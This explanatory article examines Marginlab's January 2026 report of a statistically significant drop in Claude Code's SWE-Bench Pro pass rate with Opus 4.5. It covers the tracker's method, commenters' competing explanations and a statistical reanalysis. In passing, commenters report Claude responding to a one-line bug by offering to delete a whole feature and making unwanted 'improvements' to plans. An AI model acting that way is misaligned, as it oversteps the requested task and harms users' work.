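# Marginlab's January 2026 report of a performance drop in Claude Code with Opus 4.5

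## What Marginlab's tracker measured and what it showed

On 29 January 2026 Marginlab, an independent site that tests AI coding tools, reported that Claude Code had become worse at programming tasks. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands on a user's computer. Marginlab runs a coding test on it every day and compares the results with a baseline. That day, the results pooled over thirty days were 4.1 percentage points below the baseline. Marginlab marked the gap as statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce. Its companion page for Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, showed no significant change.

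A user called qwesr123 posted the result on Hacker News, and the mirror site frontpage has a copy of the thread. Some commenters took the result as confirmation that Anthropic was quietly serving a cheaper version of its model. Others thought the test was too small to justify alarm. An engineer from the Claude Code team wrote that the company had found a fault in Claude Code and had already rolled it back. Assessing these explanations requires knowing what the tracker counted and compared.

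### The model and the program around it

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *134 posts tagged "claude-code"*, describes Claude Code as a terminal coding agent that lets Claude "run tools in a loop on your own machine". A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Claude Code sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. When the model outputs a tool request, such as a search of the code for a function name, Claude Code runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model outputs no more tool requests and reports that the task is finished.

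People who test agents call the program surrounding the model the harness. In January 2026, Marginlab's test used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, with Claude Code as the harness. Anthropic makes both and can change them independently.

Results on HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents hosted at Princeton University, show how much the harness matters. One of its tests, CORE-Bench Hard, requires an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to HAL's page *Claude Code*, Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% in Anthropic's harness. The page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the same model at 42.22% in a harness called CORE-Agent and 33.33% in HAL's own general-purpose harness. The CORE-Agent run cost $169, and the Claude Code run cost $87. A routine update changes a harness far less than replacing it does, but a four-point change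 is small compared with these gaps, and nobody could assume in advance that it came from the model.

### How a SWE-Bench Pro task works

Marginlab reruns a test drawn from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. Each task is based on a past change to a real code repository. The benchmark's makers restore the code to its state before the change and write a description of the bug to fix or the feature to add. The agent receives the code and the description, then explores and edits the code until it judges the task complete.

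A grading script then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some failed on the old code and must now pass. Others passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches a fix that breaks something elsewhere. The attempt passes only if all of these tests succeed, so a nearly correct solution scores the same as no solution.

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, which released the benchmark. The 731 tasks in the public set come from open-source projects under strong copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who redistributes the code to do so on the same terms. Scale Labs regards these licences as a legal deterrent against using the code as training data, since a model trained on a task might recall the answer instead of working it out. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases. The Center for AI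 Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* adds that the public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, whereas the earlier SWE-Bench Verified had 500 tasks, all in Python. Marginlab presumably chose its tasks from the public set.

### One day's run

Every day, Marginlab had Claude Code attempt 50 tasks once each. Each attempt is a trial, and the pass rate is the share of trials that pass.

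The fullest description of the method is in a later version of the page, from after Marginlab had moved on to the next model, Opus 4.6. *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, a summary posted under the name qwesr123, quotes it. The tasks are "a curated, contamination-resistant subset" of SWE-Bench-Pro. Marginlab runs them in the Claude Code command-line program that customers install, always using the latest release and the best model available. Comments from 29 January describe the same setup for Opus 4.5.

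This is an unusual way to run a benchmark. CAIS wants to compare models, so it tests them all in the same set-up and can attribute differences in score to the models. Marginlab wanted to know whether the product was getting worse for its users, who receive updates to the harness as they are released. With Marginlab's method, a lower score could come from the model, the servers that run it, or a recent update to Claude Code, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish between these causes. In the January thread, a user called stared asked for a record of the Claude Code version used in each run and a parallel series with a harness that never changed.

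Marginlab pools the trials over one day, seven days and thirty days. It treats each trial as a Bernoulli variable, meaning an event with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability of each. From the number of passes, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for each period, using a method that would capture the true pass rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The page also displays a threshold, the smallest change from the baseline that Marginlab will call significant. Marginlab follows the usual standard, which counts a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty when the true pass rate had not changed.

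More trials mean a lower threshold, because lucky and unlucky results increasingly cancel out. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds from the Opus 4.6 version of the page as about 13.8 points at 50 trials (one day of complete runs), 4.8 points at 350 (one week) and 2.3 points at 1,400 (four weeks). Several commenters doubted that Marginlab had calculated its thresholds correctly.

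### Who built it, why, and at what cost

Marginlab describes itself as an "independent third party with no affiliation to frontier model providers". One commenter in the January thread noted that its blog posts are signed "JB". Marginlab started the project in response to Anthropic's September 2025 account of infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse, saying it wanted "to offer a resource to detect such degradations in the future".

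Users had long complained that models deteriorate after release, but they had little evidence beyond their own impressions. A user called Uehreka wrote in the frontpage copy of the thread that, without regularly repeated tests, it was hard to confirm or refute a claim that Anthropic had dumbed down a model. Another commenter, who runs a product built on language models, wrote that heavy users always report decline, even when all the company's statistics show the opposite.

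Money limited what Marginlab could do about this. In early January, the project's developer estimated that a daily run would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, the rates Anthropic charges for metered access to its models. Willison recorded Opus 4.5's rates at its release as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. The estimate works out to $2 to $3 per trial, or $3,000 to $4,500 for a thirty-day month. Marginlab instead ran the test through a $200-a-month subscription.

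Critics wanted a larger sample, but that would have been expensive. A commenter who identified himself as a co-author of SWE-bench, the original benchmark in this family, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, for a total of 1,500 to 3,000 trials. At $2 to $3 each, those trials would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. The developer acknowledged that the intervals for a single day were "quite large and not super useful at the moment", said that weekly pooling was more sensitive, and hoped to use larger samples later.

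Using a subscription also limited the tracker to one of the routes through which Anthropic serves Claude. Anthropic also offers Claude through its API and Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, and a commenter called bredren suggested labelled runs for each route. At least one user claimed that switching from a subscription to the API made bad behaviour vanish at once. Marginlab's figures can neither support nor refute this anecdote because they include no API runs.

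### The figures of 29 January

Marginlab's snapshot put the baseline at 58% and compared three windows with it.

| Window | Trials | Pass rate | Change from the 58% baseline | Change needed for significance | Marked significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 50% | −8 points | 14.0 points | No |
| Seven days | 250 | 53% | −4.8 points | 5.6 points | No |
| Thirty days | 655 | 54% | −4.1 points | 3.4 points | Yes |

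At the baseline rate, Claude Code would pass 29 of the 50 trials in a day's run. It passed 25, and the tracker would have flagged a drop to 22. Over seven days it passed about 133 trials, compared with 145 at the baseline rate, and two fewer passes would have brought the weekly figure to its threshold. Over thirty days it passed about 353 of 655 trials, about 27 fewer than the 380 expected at the baseline rate. That drop exceeded the thirty-day threshold by about five trials.

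Marginlab labelled only the thirty-day drop statistically significant, though it was the smallest in the table. The one-day drop was the largest and the least informative. Several readers confused the time windows. A commenter called aorist asked how Marginlab could detect a significant difference between 58% and 50% when the margin was 14 points either way. Marginlab had not found that one-day difference significant, as it was well inside the margin. Aorist also observed that the intervals on the charts nearly always included the baseline. This is normal with small samples, and a modest difference can emerge from several hundred pooled trials without being visible on any given day.

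At 50 trials a day, seven complete days would have produced 350 trials, but Marginlab's seven-day window had only 250, the equivalent of five days. The thirty-day window could cover only about three weeks of testing, because the chart began on 8 January. Daily testing over those weeks would have produced about 1,050 trials, but the window had 655, or just over thirteen full runs. Marginlab must have skipped some days or completed only part of some runs.

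### A drop from a baseline, not from the month before

In the post that drew attention to the tracker, qwesr123 described a statistically significant drop of about 4% "over the past month". Many people thought this compared one month with another. One commenter, crazygringo, guessed that Marginlab had compared the latest thirty days with the previous thirty, and asked why the charts did not go back far enough to show both.

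Marginlab's record started on 8 January, so there was no earlier month to compare with. All three changes in the table are differences from the same 58%. "Over the past month" refers to the period over which Marginlab pooled its trials. It does not mean that Claude Code began the month at 58% and ended it at 54%.

The table gives a reason to doubt that slide, because Claude Code's average was already almost four points below the baseline before the final week began. The thirty-day pool includes the seven-day trials, so subtracting the roughly 133 passes in 250 trials from the roughly 353 in 655 leaves about 220 passes in 405 earlier trials, or 54%. The final week lowered the average only slightly. An average over two weeks can conceal good and bad days, and antirez, a sceptic in the thread, remarked that the line went up and down throughout.

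### Was the starting date chosen afterwards?

A commenter called eterm asked why the chart began on 8 January when Opus 4.5 had been available since November, and wondered whether that day had been an unusually high point. Eterm added that the Wayback Machine, a web archive, held no copy of the site from before 29 January, the date the page gave for its last update. Eterm argued that a benchmark of this kind should start counting from the day of publication, and that going back to an earlier date looked "a bit cherry-picked". Others suggested more ordinary explanations: Marginlab had started testing on 8 January, it had needed time to gather data before announcing anything, and people had been away over the holidays.

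The tracker's data very probably start on 8 January simply because that is when it began running. The exchange in which the developer discussed costs was online by 10 January, when a copy was stored. It described a daily run of 50 SWE-bench tasks with Opus 4.5, directly in the command-line program, with results pooled weekly. A user asked whether the project also tracked subtler changes, such as rising token use, and the developer replied that this was on the roadmap. Marginlab's page for Opus 4.6 later included token counts, running time and the number of tool calls. The stored exchange does not name Marginlab, so the identification depends on these details, which match closely. If it is correct, the tracker was public two days after its first data point, and its developer could not have chosen 8 January by looking back over three weeks of results.

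The empty archive is weak evidence because the Wayback Machine misses many small sites. This one existed earlier, since qwesr123 had submitted a Marginlab blog post, *SWE-Bench*, to Hacker News by 18 December 2025.

The accusation is also flawed because starting on an exceptionally good day would have made the reported drop smaller. If 8 January was such a day, it would have added extra passes to the thirty-day pool and pulled its average up towards 58%. A good start could exaggerate the drop only if Marginlab had also used those first days to set the baseline.

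### Where the 58% came from

A commenter called drc500free asked what made the chosen level a "baseline" against which a statistical test would be appropriate. Nobody in the thread answered. Marginlab describes its daily runs, windows and confidence intervals, but not where the 58% baseline came from. It may have come from trials before 8 January or from the first days on the chart. In the second case, Marginlab would have been comparing some trials with a baseline that included them. The number of trials also matters, because a baseline drawn from a few days of testing could easily be several points too high or too low, and that error would affect every figure in the table.

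Marginlab also did not make clear whether it ran the same 50 tasks each day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* refers in passing to "fixed task subsets", and the SWE-bench co-author also assumed a single set of 50. Marginlab's own phrase, "a curated subset", could equally describe a larger pool from which it drew 50 at a time. If the tasks changed from day to day, some of the movement in the chart would come from differences in their difficulty, whereas a fixed set would rule out an unlucky draw of hard tasks as the explanation for a bad day.

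## Four explanations of the drop

Marginlab's figures show that the pass rate fell but not why. Hacker News commenters on 29 January suggested four explanations: Anthropic was saving money, Claude Code had a fault, the drop was due to chance, or users had become harder to please. Most commenters had measured nothing, and very few had inside knowledge. Their comments, which frontpage preserves, record what regular users believed and are not evidence of a cause.

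### Saving money

Many commenters suspected that Anthropic launches a model at full strength, then gives customers something cheaper under the same name, either later or whenever its servers are busy. Anthropic denies this. The user Trufa, who admitted having no inside knowledge, described a cycle in which the company accepts high costs at launch to win customers, then cuts each customer's computing power. Another user, dajonker, suspected gradual quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run. Dajonker saw a second motive in making the next release look better by comparison.

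Anthropic does face cost pressure. Futurism's *Claude Code Red* quotes the company as saying that one customer on a $200 plan "consumed tens of thousands in model usage". Marginlab's own test was a smaller example, since it ran on a subscription for a fraction of its API price. By April 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting allegations, some from Anthropic's competitors, that the company was deliberately degrading Claude because it lacked computing capacity.

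Anthropic could also save computing power in ways that customers cannot see. The commenter exitb wrote that an overloaded provider can either refuse requests or adjust settings so that each request takes less work. Both annoy customers, "but only one is obvious". Besides quantization, commenters mentioned smaller models, trimmed conversation histories and a lower setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Chrisjj thought reduced thinking was the more likely cause, because secretly substituting a cheaper model would be fraud, whereas Anthropic had made no promise about thinking time.

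A user called vidarh quoted the terms of the plans and said they gave subscribers little contractual protection. In December 2025, Anthropic told subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan at the time, that it might manage capacity by limiting "model and feature usage, at our discretion", and it kept that phrase in a later version of the page. The phrase is about how much customers may use, but vidarh read it as also allowing Anthropic to provide a weaker model.

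Several people said that Claude got worse at particular times of day. Embedding-shape, who was in central Europe, said that both Claude Code and Codex seemed worse from the afternoon, about when Americans wake up, and that the same prompt often worked better the next morning. Embedding-shape had not measured this and conceded that evening tiredness might explain it. Mattmanser put the decline at 2 p.m. British time. F7F7F7 put it between 1 p.m. and 8 or 9 p.m. on the US east coast, which starts four hours after mattmanser's time, and had no trouble at night or on weekends.

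Anthropic later confirmed that demand has a daily peak. The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers use up their five-hour allowances faster between 13:00 and 19:00 GMT. Anthropic dropped this restriction for Claude Code when it announced new computing capacity in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The peak hours fit the two European reports but overlap with F7F7F7's bad period for only one hour. The restriction affected how much people could use Claude and does not show that the answers got worse.

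Commenters also disagreed about whether paying by the token avoided the problem. Acuozzo, the user whose problems had stopped after switching to the API, argued that Anthropic has little reason to skimp on customers who pay for every token. But jampa, who was already using the API, described the same kind of period of poor performance, in which Claude would respond to a one-line bug by offering to delete the whole feature.

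The sceptic antirez argued that if Anthropic were replacing Opus 4.5 with its cheaper model Sonnet 4.5 when it ran short of hardware, the chart should look like a "square wave", dropping sharply to Sonnet's level and later jumping back. Marginlab could find that level by running Sonnet on the same tasks. Antirez saw only small ups and downs in the chart and concluded that it did not show a substitution. A subtler change, such as having Opus think slightly less, would produce a much smaller step. Another commenter, GoatInGrey, suggested that Anthropic could recognise Marginlab's prompts and send them to the full model. In that case, even a perfectly steady score could not rule out that other users were getting a worse one.

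### A fault in the product

Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, posting as trq_, wrote in the thread that Anthropic had introduced a "harness issue" on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. Shihipar advised everyone to update. When users asked what the issue was, another commenter, airstrike, took the phrase to mean a problem in the loop that runs Claude's tool requests, not in the model itself.

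This explanation fits the way Marginlab tested, because a mistake in an update would reach the test as quickly as it reached customers. Shihipar said that Anthropic does test for such regressions, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for many kinds of work, and a change can help with some while hurting others. The team had since added tests to catch this fault.

Users had blamed updates before. The user Stared linked to a complaint on GitHub that Claude Code had got worse with version 2.0.76. Some people had gone back to 2.0.62 as a result. Another user, vmg12, had seen Claude making unwanted "improvements" to plans before 26 January. If these reports are right, the fault Shihipar described was not the only one.

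A lower score could even result from a change that helped customers. A commenter called gpm suggested that Anthropic might have started with instructions for Claude Code that happened to suit the benchmark unusually well, then revised them as it learned how people used the product.

Server faults are another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) traces about two hours of trouble on 12 and 13 January to mismatched settings that sent too much traffic to some machines. Anthropic reported more errors on 25 January, and *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) records another episode on the morning of 28 January and a recurrence about two hours later. All of these dates fall within Marginlab's three weeks of testing. A customer who gets an error message usually waits and tries again, as samusiam noted in the thread, whereas an automated test may record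 a failure. It is unclear how Marginlab treated trials that such errors interrupted.

### Chance

The SWE-bench co-author posting as ofirpress, who recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, thought much of the movement on the chart could come from testing only 50 tasks once a day. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same agent can solve a borderline task one day and fail it the next. Repeating the runs averages out this luck, and adding tasks makes the score depend less on a few borderline ones.

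Ofirpress also counted overloaded servers among the sources of random variation. Davidzheng objected that a tracker like this should detect a decline caused by overload. Someone checking whether Anthropic has altered the model can treat overload as noise, but customers get worse answers whether the cause is overload or a changed model.

Other critics objected to Marginlab's statistics. IshKebab called the "statistically significant" labels misleading and wanted them removed. Crazygringo argued that Marginlab seemed to allow for uncertainty in the earlier value but not in the new one, although both are uncertain. Goldenarm called a daily figure with a 14-point threshold meaningless and said the monthly figure should have been the default, a criticism that does not undermine the thirty-day result.

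Luck can mislead individual users as well. Merlindru imagined a model that gets 2% of prompts badly wrong, and wondered whether a few lucky weeks might have raised expectations, so that ordinary luck then seemed disappointing. The arithmetic supports this. Over 100 prompts, about 13% of users would see no bad failures, and about 14% would see four or more. Roughly one user in fifty would go from no failures in the first hundred prompts to four or more in the second, with no change in the model. Among many thousands of users, that is enough people to produce a large number of sincere complaints.

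### Changed perception

Some commenters thought the users had changed. One, eli, compared the complaints to a "honeymoon-hangover effect", in which people notice more flaws the longer they use something. BoorishBears, the commenter from the first section who runs a product built on language models, offered more specific causes. Users' conversations grow longer, which makes models perform worse. A user may repeat the "same task" on a project that has grown for another month, or may have stopped including a helpful detail from earlier prompts.

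BoorishBears had also seen the reverse. Several times, the company announced a change to its system that had not yet reached customers, and users "immediately flooded in with praise" for the return of the missing performance. BoorishBears gave no figures, but *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a similar result from controlled experiments. Participants solved word puzzles with a sham AI system that gave them no help. The description they read beforehand changed how well they expected to do, and they still believed afterwards that their performance had improved. The description had no direct effect on the number of errors they made.

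The best evidence that standards rise comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The researchers studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. They selected about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

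A change in the questions could have produced the same trend, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on easy, single-question English prompts. The share of votes rejecting both answers still rose by 1.30 points a month. It also rose when they tracked the same voters by network address, and newcomers in later months were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, voters who did pick a winner chose the stronger model as often as before, so people could still tell a better answer from a worse one.

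These votes are about chat answers, and the data end well before Claude Code existed. They also cannot show whether people had come to demand more or had become better at spotting flaws. At 1.71 points a month, the share of rejections would rise by little more than a point over Marginlab's three weeks. That could produce steady complaints, but it does not explain why a user like kilroy123, who used Claude for five to ten hours a day, found it "way dumber" in the last week alone.

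Opinion doesn't always get worse over time, either. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a language model to classify the sentiment of Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025. In the fourteen months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, posts about OpenAI became steadily more negative, as we would expect if users' standards were rising. But from late 2023 to late 2025, negative posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27%, and positive ones rose from about 20% to 35%. Anthropic released several better models in that time, so this trend can't show how people judged any one model as it aged, but it does show that rising standards don't always outweigh real improvement.

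*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) supports BoorishBears's point about growing projects with an experiment in which 15 coding agents built programs in stages. At each stage the agent received new requirements and had to extend its own earlier code, with no memory of the previous conversation. Between the first stage and the last, the share of attempts that passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Some of the fall in the pass rate may come from harder requirements or from agents that crashed partway, which scored zero on the remaining stages. A user would still see an agent handle a young project well and struggle with it later, even if the model had never changed.

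One commenter, Topfi, had taken precautions against this by keeping a set of test prompts and always starting from a fresh copy of the same code. Topfi found that Opus 4.5 was as good at coding as it had been in December, but that since the third week of January it had been giving wrong answers to some questions unrelated to coding, such as which materials go with a particular bag fabric. These are one person's tests, but the results are harder to attribute to mood or a growing project than most of the complaints.

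### Which explanations can be true together

Changed perception cannot lower Marginlab's pass rate, because a script grades every attempt by the same standard. The code does not grow from one day to the next either, because each SWE-Bench Pro task starts from the same restored copy. Perception can explain why people complained and why so many believed the chart, but the 4.1-point drop needs another cause. Someone who thinks that nothing happened in January therefore has to explain the chart by chance and the complaints by perception.

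A cost-saving measure, a fault and chance can all lower the score, and their effects can add up. A small real decline and a few unlucky trials could together have pushed the drop past Marginlab's threshold. A fault that lasted from 26 to 28 January would not rule out a separate, older cost-saving measure, nor would such a measure rule out the fault.

Saving and faults can also be hard to tell apart, because a deliberate change can do unintended harm. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude to be less wordy. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April because, together with other changes to the prompt, it had made Claude worse at coding. This was one of several changes behind that spring's complaints. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

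The timing of complaints does not show which explanation is correct. In a September 2026 Hacker News discussion, *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, a user called taurath wrote that Claude gets worse a week or two after each new model comes out. That pattern would appear if the company cut costs after a launch, but also if customers' excitement wore off. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) had suggested the second possibility in April, calling it habituation.

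Measurements can separate the explanations better than complaints can. The table below divides the saving explanation in two, because a cut made only under load would come and go, while one made after launch would last. A single daily run would detect a cut under load only if it ran during busy hours, which is why several commenters wanted Marginlab to test more than once a day. Token use could also help distinguish the causes, because less thinking produces fewer tokens, whereas a confused agent may use more. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* points out that a falling pass rate alongside a jump in tool calls may mean the agent is taking more steps to solve the same tasks.

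| Explanation | Shape of the daily curve | Timing | Codex | Older versions of Claude Code | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving under load | Sharp drops and full recoveries | Busy hours, mostly on weekdays | Steady, unless OpenAI does the same | Drop too, if the change is on the servers | Lower if Claude thinks less; no clear prediction for quantization |
| Saving after launch | A lasting step down or a slow slide | Weeks after a release | Steady, unless OpenAI does the same | Drop too, if the change is on the servers | Lower if Claude thinks less; no clear prediction for quantization |
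| Fault in Claude Code | A sudden drop, then a recovery | 26 to 28 January | Steady | Unaffected | Probably a sudden change, up or down |
| Chance | Irregular movement around an unchanged average | No pattern | Irregular movement of its own | No consistent difference | No lasting change |
| Changed perception | No decline, although complaints increase | Complaints build up over months of use | No decline, with similar complaints | No difference | Unchanged in the test; higher in users' growing projects |

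## Whether a 4.1-point drop can be told from chance

Chance is the only one of the four explanations that can be tested directly with Marginlab's totals. The test is how often Claude Code would fall 4.1 points short of its baseline over 655 trials if nothing about it had changed. The answer ranges from almost never to more often than not, depending on assumptions that Marginlab's description neither confirms nor rules out.

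### The test against a fixed 58%

Suppose that Claude Code's true pass rate was still 58%, and that each trial had a 58% chance of passing regardless of earlier results. Batches of 655 trials would then average 380 passes, with a standard deviation of √(655 × 0.58 × 0.42), or 12.6 passes. About two in three batches would land within 12.6 passes of 380, and 95% would land within 25. Claude Code's total of about 353 is 27 below the average, just outside the 95% range.

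Statisticians usually do this calculation in percentages and call the result the standard error, which here is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655), or 1.93 points. The 4.1-point drop is 2.1 standard errors. The two-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least that far from 58% in either direction, is 3.4% using a bell curve and about 3.7% counting whole passes. The chance of a drop at least that large is about 1.9%. All of these are below the customary 5% threshold.

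The calculation behind the p-value of 0.037 assumes that nothing had changed, so the result does not mean there was a 96% chance that Claude Code was worse. Estimating that chance also requires a judgment about how common real declines are. The 353 passes are about 9.5 times as likely if the true rate was 53.9%, the rate that fits them best, as they are if it was 58%. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a real decline that month should therefore raise that to at most about 70%, and someone who started at 5% should raise it to at most about 33%.

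The size of any decline is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.1-point drop runs from about 0.3 to 7.9 points, so the data fit either a trivial decline or a severe one.

### How Marginlab probably set its thresholds

Marginlab published its thresholds but not the formula it used to calculate them. The table compares the January thresholds with those produced by three standard methods, all using a fixed 58% baseline.

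| Trials | Published threshold | One-sided 5%, whole passes | Two-sided 5%, bell curve | Two-sided 5%, whole passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| 250 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 655 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The one-sided count fits best. It finds the highest number of passes for which an unchanged agent has less than a 5% chance of doing that badly or worse. For 50 trials that number is 22, because an unchanged agent would get 22 or fewer about 3.3% of the time and 23 or fewer about 6% of the time. Twenty-two passes is 44%, which is 14 points below the baseline.

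The thresholds for Opus 4.6 in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* fit the same reading. They are 13.8 points at 50 trials, 4.8 at 350 and 2.3 at 1,400. A bell-curve threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so one that starts at 13.8 would fall to 5.2 and then 2.6. A one-sided count from a baseline of 55.8%, chosen here to match the first threshold, gives 13.8, 4.7 and 2.2. This is still a reconstruction, and a different method could produce similar numbers.

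If it is right, the critics who called the thresholds wrong were mistaken about the arithmetic, though a one-sided test makes a decline easier to flag. The choice hardly matters here, because even the strictest column of the table requires 354 passes or fewer, and Claude Code had about 353. A larger problem is the plus-or-minus sign in Marginlab's thresholds. If Marginlab marks improvements by the same margin, it would flag an unchanged agent as better or worse about 9% of the time in the thirty-day window, not 5%.

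### If the baseline is itself an estimate

Everything so far treats 58% as a known fact, but crazygringo was right that both sides of the comparison are uncertain.

Marginlab almost certainly measured its baseline itself, because the published scores are lower. CAIS measured Opus 4.5 at 51.4% on SWE-Bench Pro in a harness called Terminus-2, and lists Anthropic's own result as 51.6%. Marginlab's higher rate is unsurprising, since it used a different harness and a small selection of tasks. A measured baseline has its own standard error, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

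If the baseline also came from 655 trials, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points and the p-value about 0.13. With 250 baseline trials, they would be 3.7 points and 0.27. The baseline could come from a single day of 50 trials, since 29 passes would be exactly 58%, although a larger sample could just as easily round to 58%. A one-day baseline would have a standard error of 7 points, and an unchanged agent's pass rate would differ from it by 4.1 points or more over half the time.

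A baseline that is three points too high also stays that way, whereas bad luck in the thirty-day window drops out as new trials replace old ones. With 250 baseline trials, Marginlab's 3.4-point threshold would wrongly flag a decline about 18% of the time, and with 655 it would do so about 11% of the time. These false alarms would tend to persist, which would make them look more convincing.

For the drop to stay significant in a two-sided test, the baseline would need roughly 4,000 trials, or eighty daily runs of 50. Even if Marginlab had run its test daily from the release of Opus 4.5, it would have collected only a little over 2,000 before the chart begins. A one-sided test would need about 1,000 baseline trials. Marginlab could have collected that many by running its test for three weeks before 8 January, but it doesn't mention such a period in its description.

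Marginlab may instead have taken the baseline from the first days on the chart. If the first 250 trials had a pass rate of 58%, they contributed 145 of the 353 passes, leaving 208 passes in the other 405 trials, or 51.4%. The proper comparison is then between 58% and 51.4%, a gap of 6.6 points. This is larger than the reported 4.1 points because the early trials no longer raise the average they are compared with. But each side now has fewer trials, and the p-value is about 0.10.

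### If the same 50 tasks recur

A second correction works in Marginlab's favour. The coin model gives every trial the same 58% chance of passing, but an agent solves some tasks every time and others never. Only the borderline tasks add to the scatter from one day to the next.

The variance of a single trial, which is the square of its standard deviation, is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of passing that task. It is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and zero for one it always or never solves. If Claude Code always solved 24 tasks in a fixed set of 50, never solved 16, and solved the other 10 half the time, its average pass rate would be (24 + 5) / 50, or 58%. The average variance of a trial would be 10 × 0.25 / 50, or 0.05, compared with 0.24 in the coin model. The standard error over 655 trials would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.93. Against a known baseline, a 4.1-point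 drop would then be 4.7 standard errors, which chance would produce about three times in a million.

With such a set, one day's score would have a standard deviation of about 3 points instead of 7 and would always fall between 48% and 68%. Marginlab's daily scores could therefore show which model is closer to the truth. On the final day Claude Code passed 25 of 50 tasks, which in this example means solving only one of the ten borderline tasks. An unchanged agent would score that low or lower about one day in ninety, compared with about one day in six under the coin model.

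Marginlab's wording leaves open that it may have drawn fresh tasks at random from a large pool each day. If it did, the coin model would be correct, because some days would get harder tasks than others, and this would restore the variation in scores that a fixed set of tasks removes.

### How much coding agents vary from run to run

The example with ten borderline tasks is invented, but researchers have measured the real quantity for other agents. The largest study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next piece of text. Each of the twelve configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts.

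With everything held constant, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation and sometimes increased it. The hardware still rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it groups requests.

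Small differences like these grow because an agent builds on its own earlier output. In one pair of runs, the model Qwen3-32B had to change a class in the web framework Django. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a phrase about searching for the class and the other with a phrase about checking the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, breaking the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across the study, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

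In a more extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same agent earned no points on a task in one run and 68% of the available points in another, although the testers had reset the software to an identical state before each run. The total score can still be fairly stable when single tasks vary this much, because lucky results on some tasks offset unlucky results on others.

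Of the results Bjarnason and colleagues reported, the closest to Marginlab's 58% came from Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, which averaged 63.5% in one harness. At that rate, the coin model predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 points over 500 tasks, but the measured figure was 1.1. Over five attempts at each task, the agent solved 49% of the tasks every time and 76% at least once, so about 27% gave mixed results. In the invented example above, about 19% would give mixed results, so the example is slightly too steady but not absurd.

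Other configurations came much closer to the coin model. Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% in one harness with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, where the coin model predicts 1.9. If Claude Code varied like the median configuration, the standard error for 655 trials on a fixed task set would be about 1.3 points, or about 1.6 at the upper end of the measured range. These measurements come from different models on a different benchmark, so they give only a plausible range for Opus 4.5.

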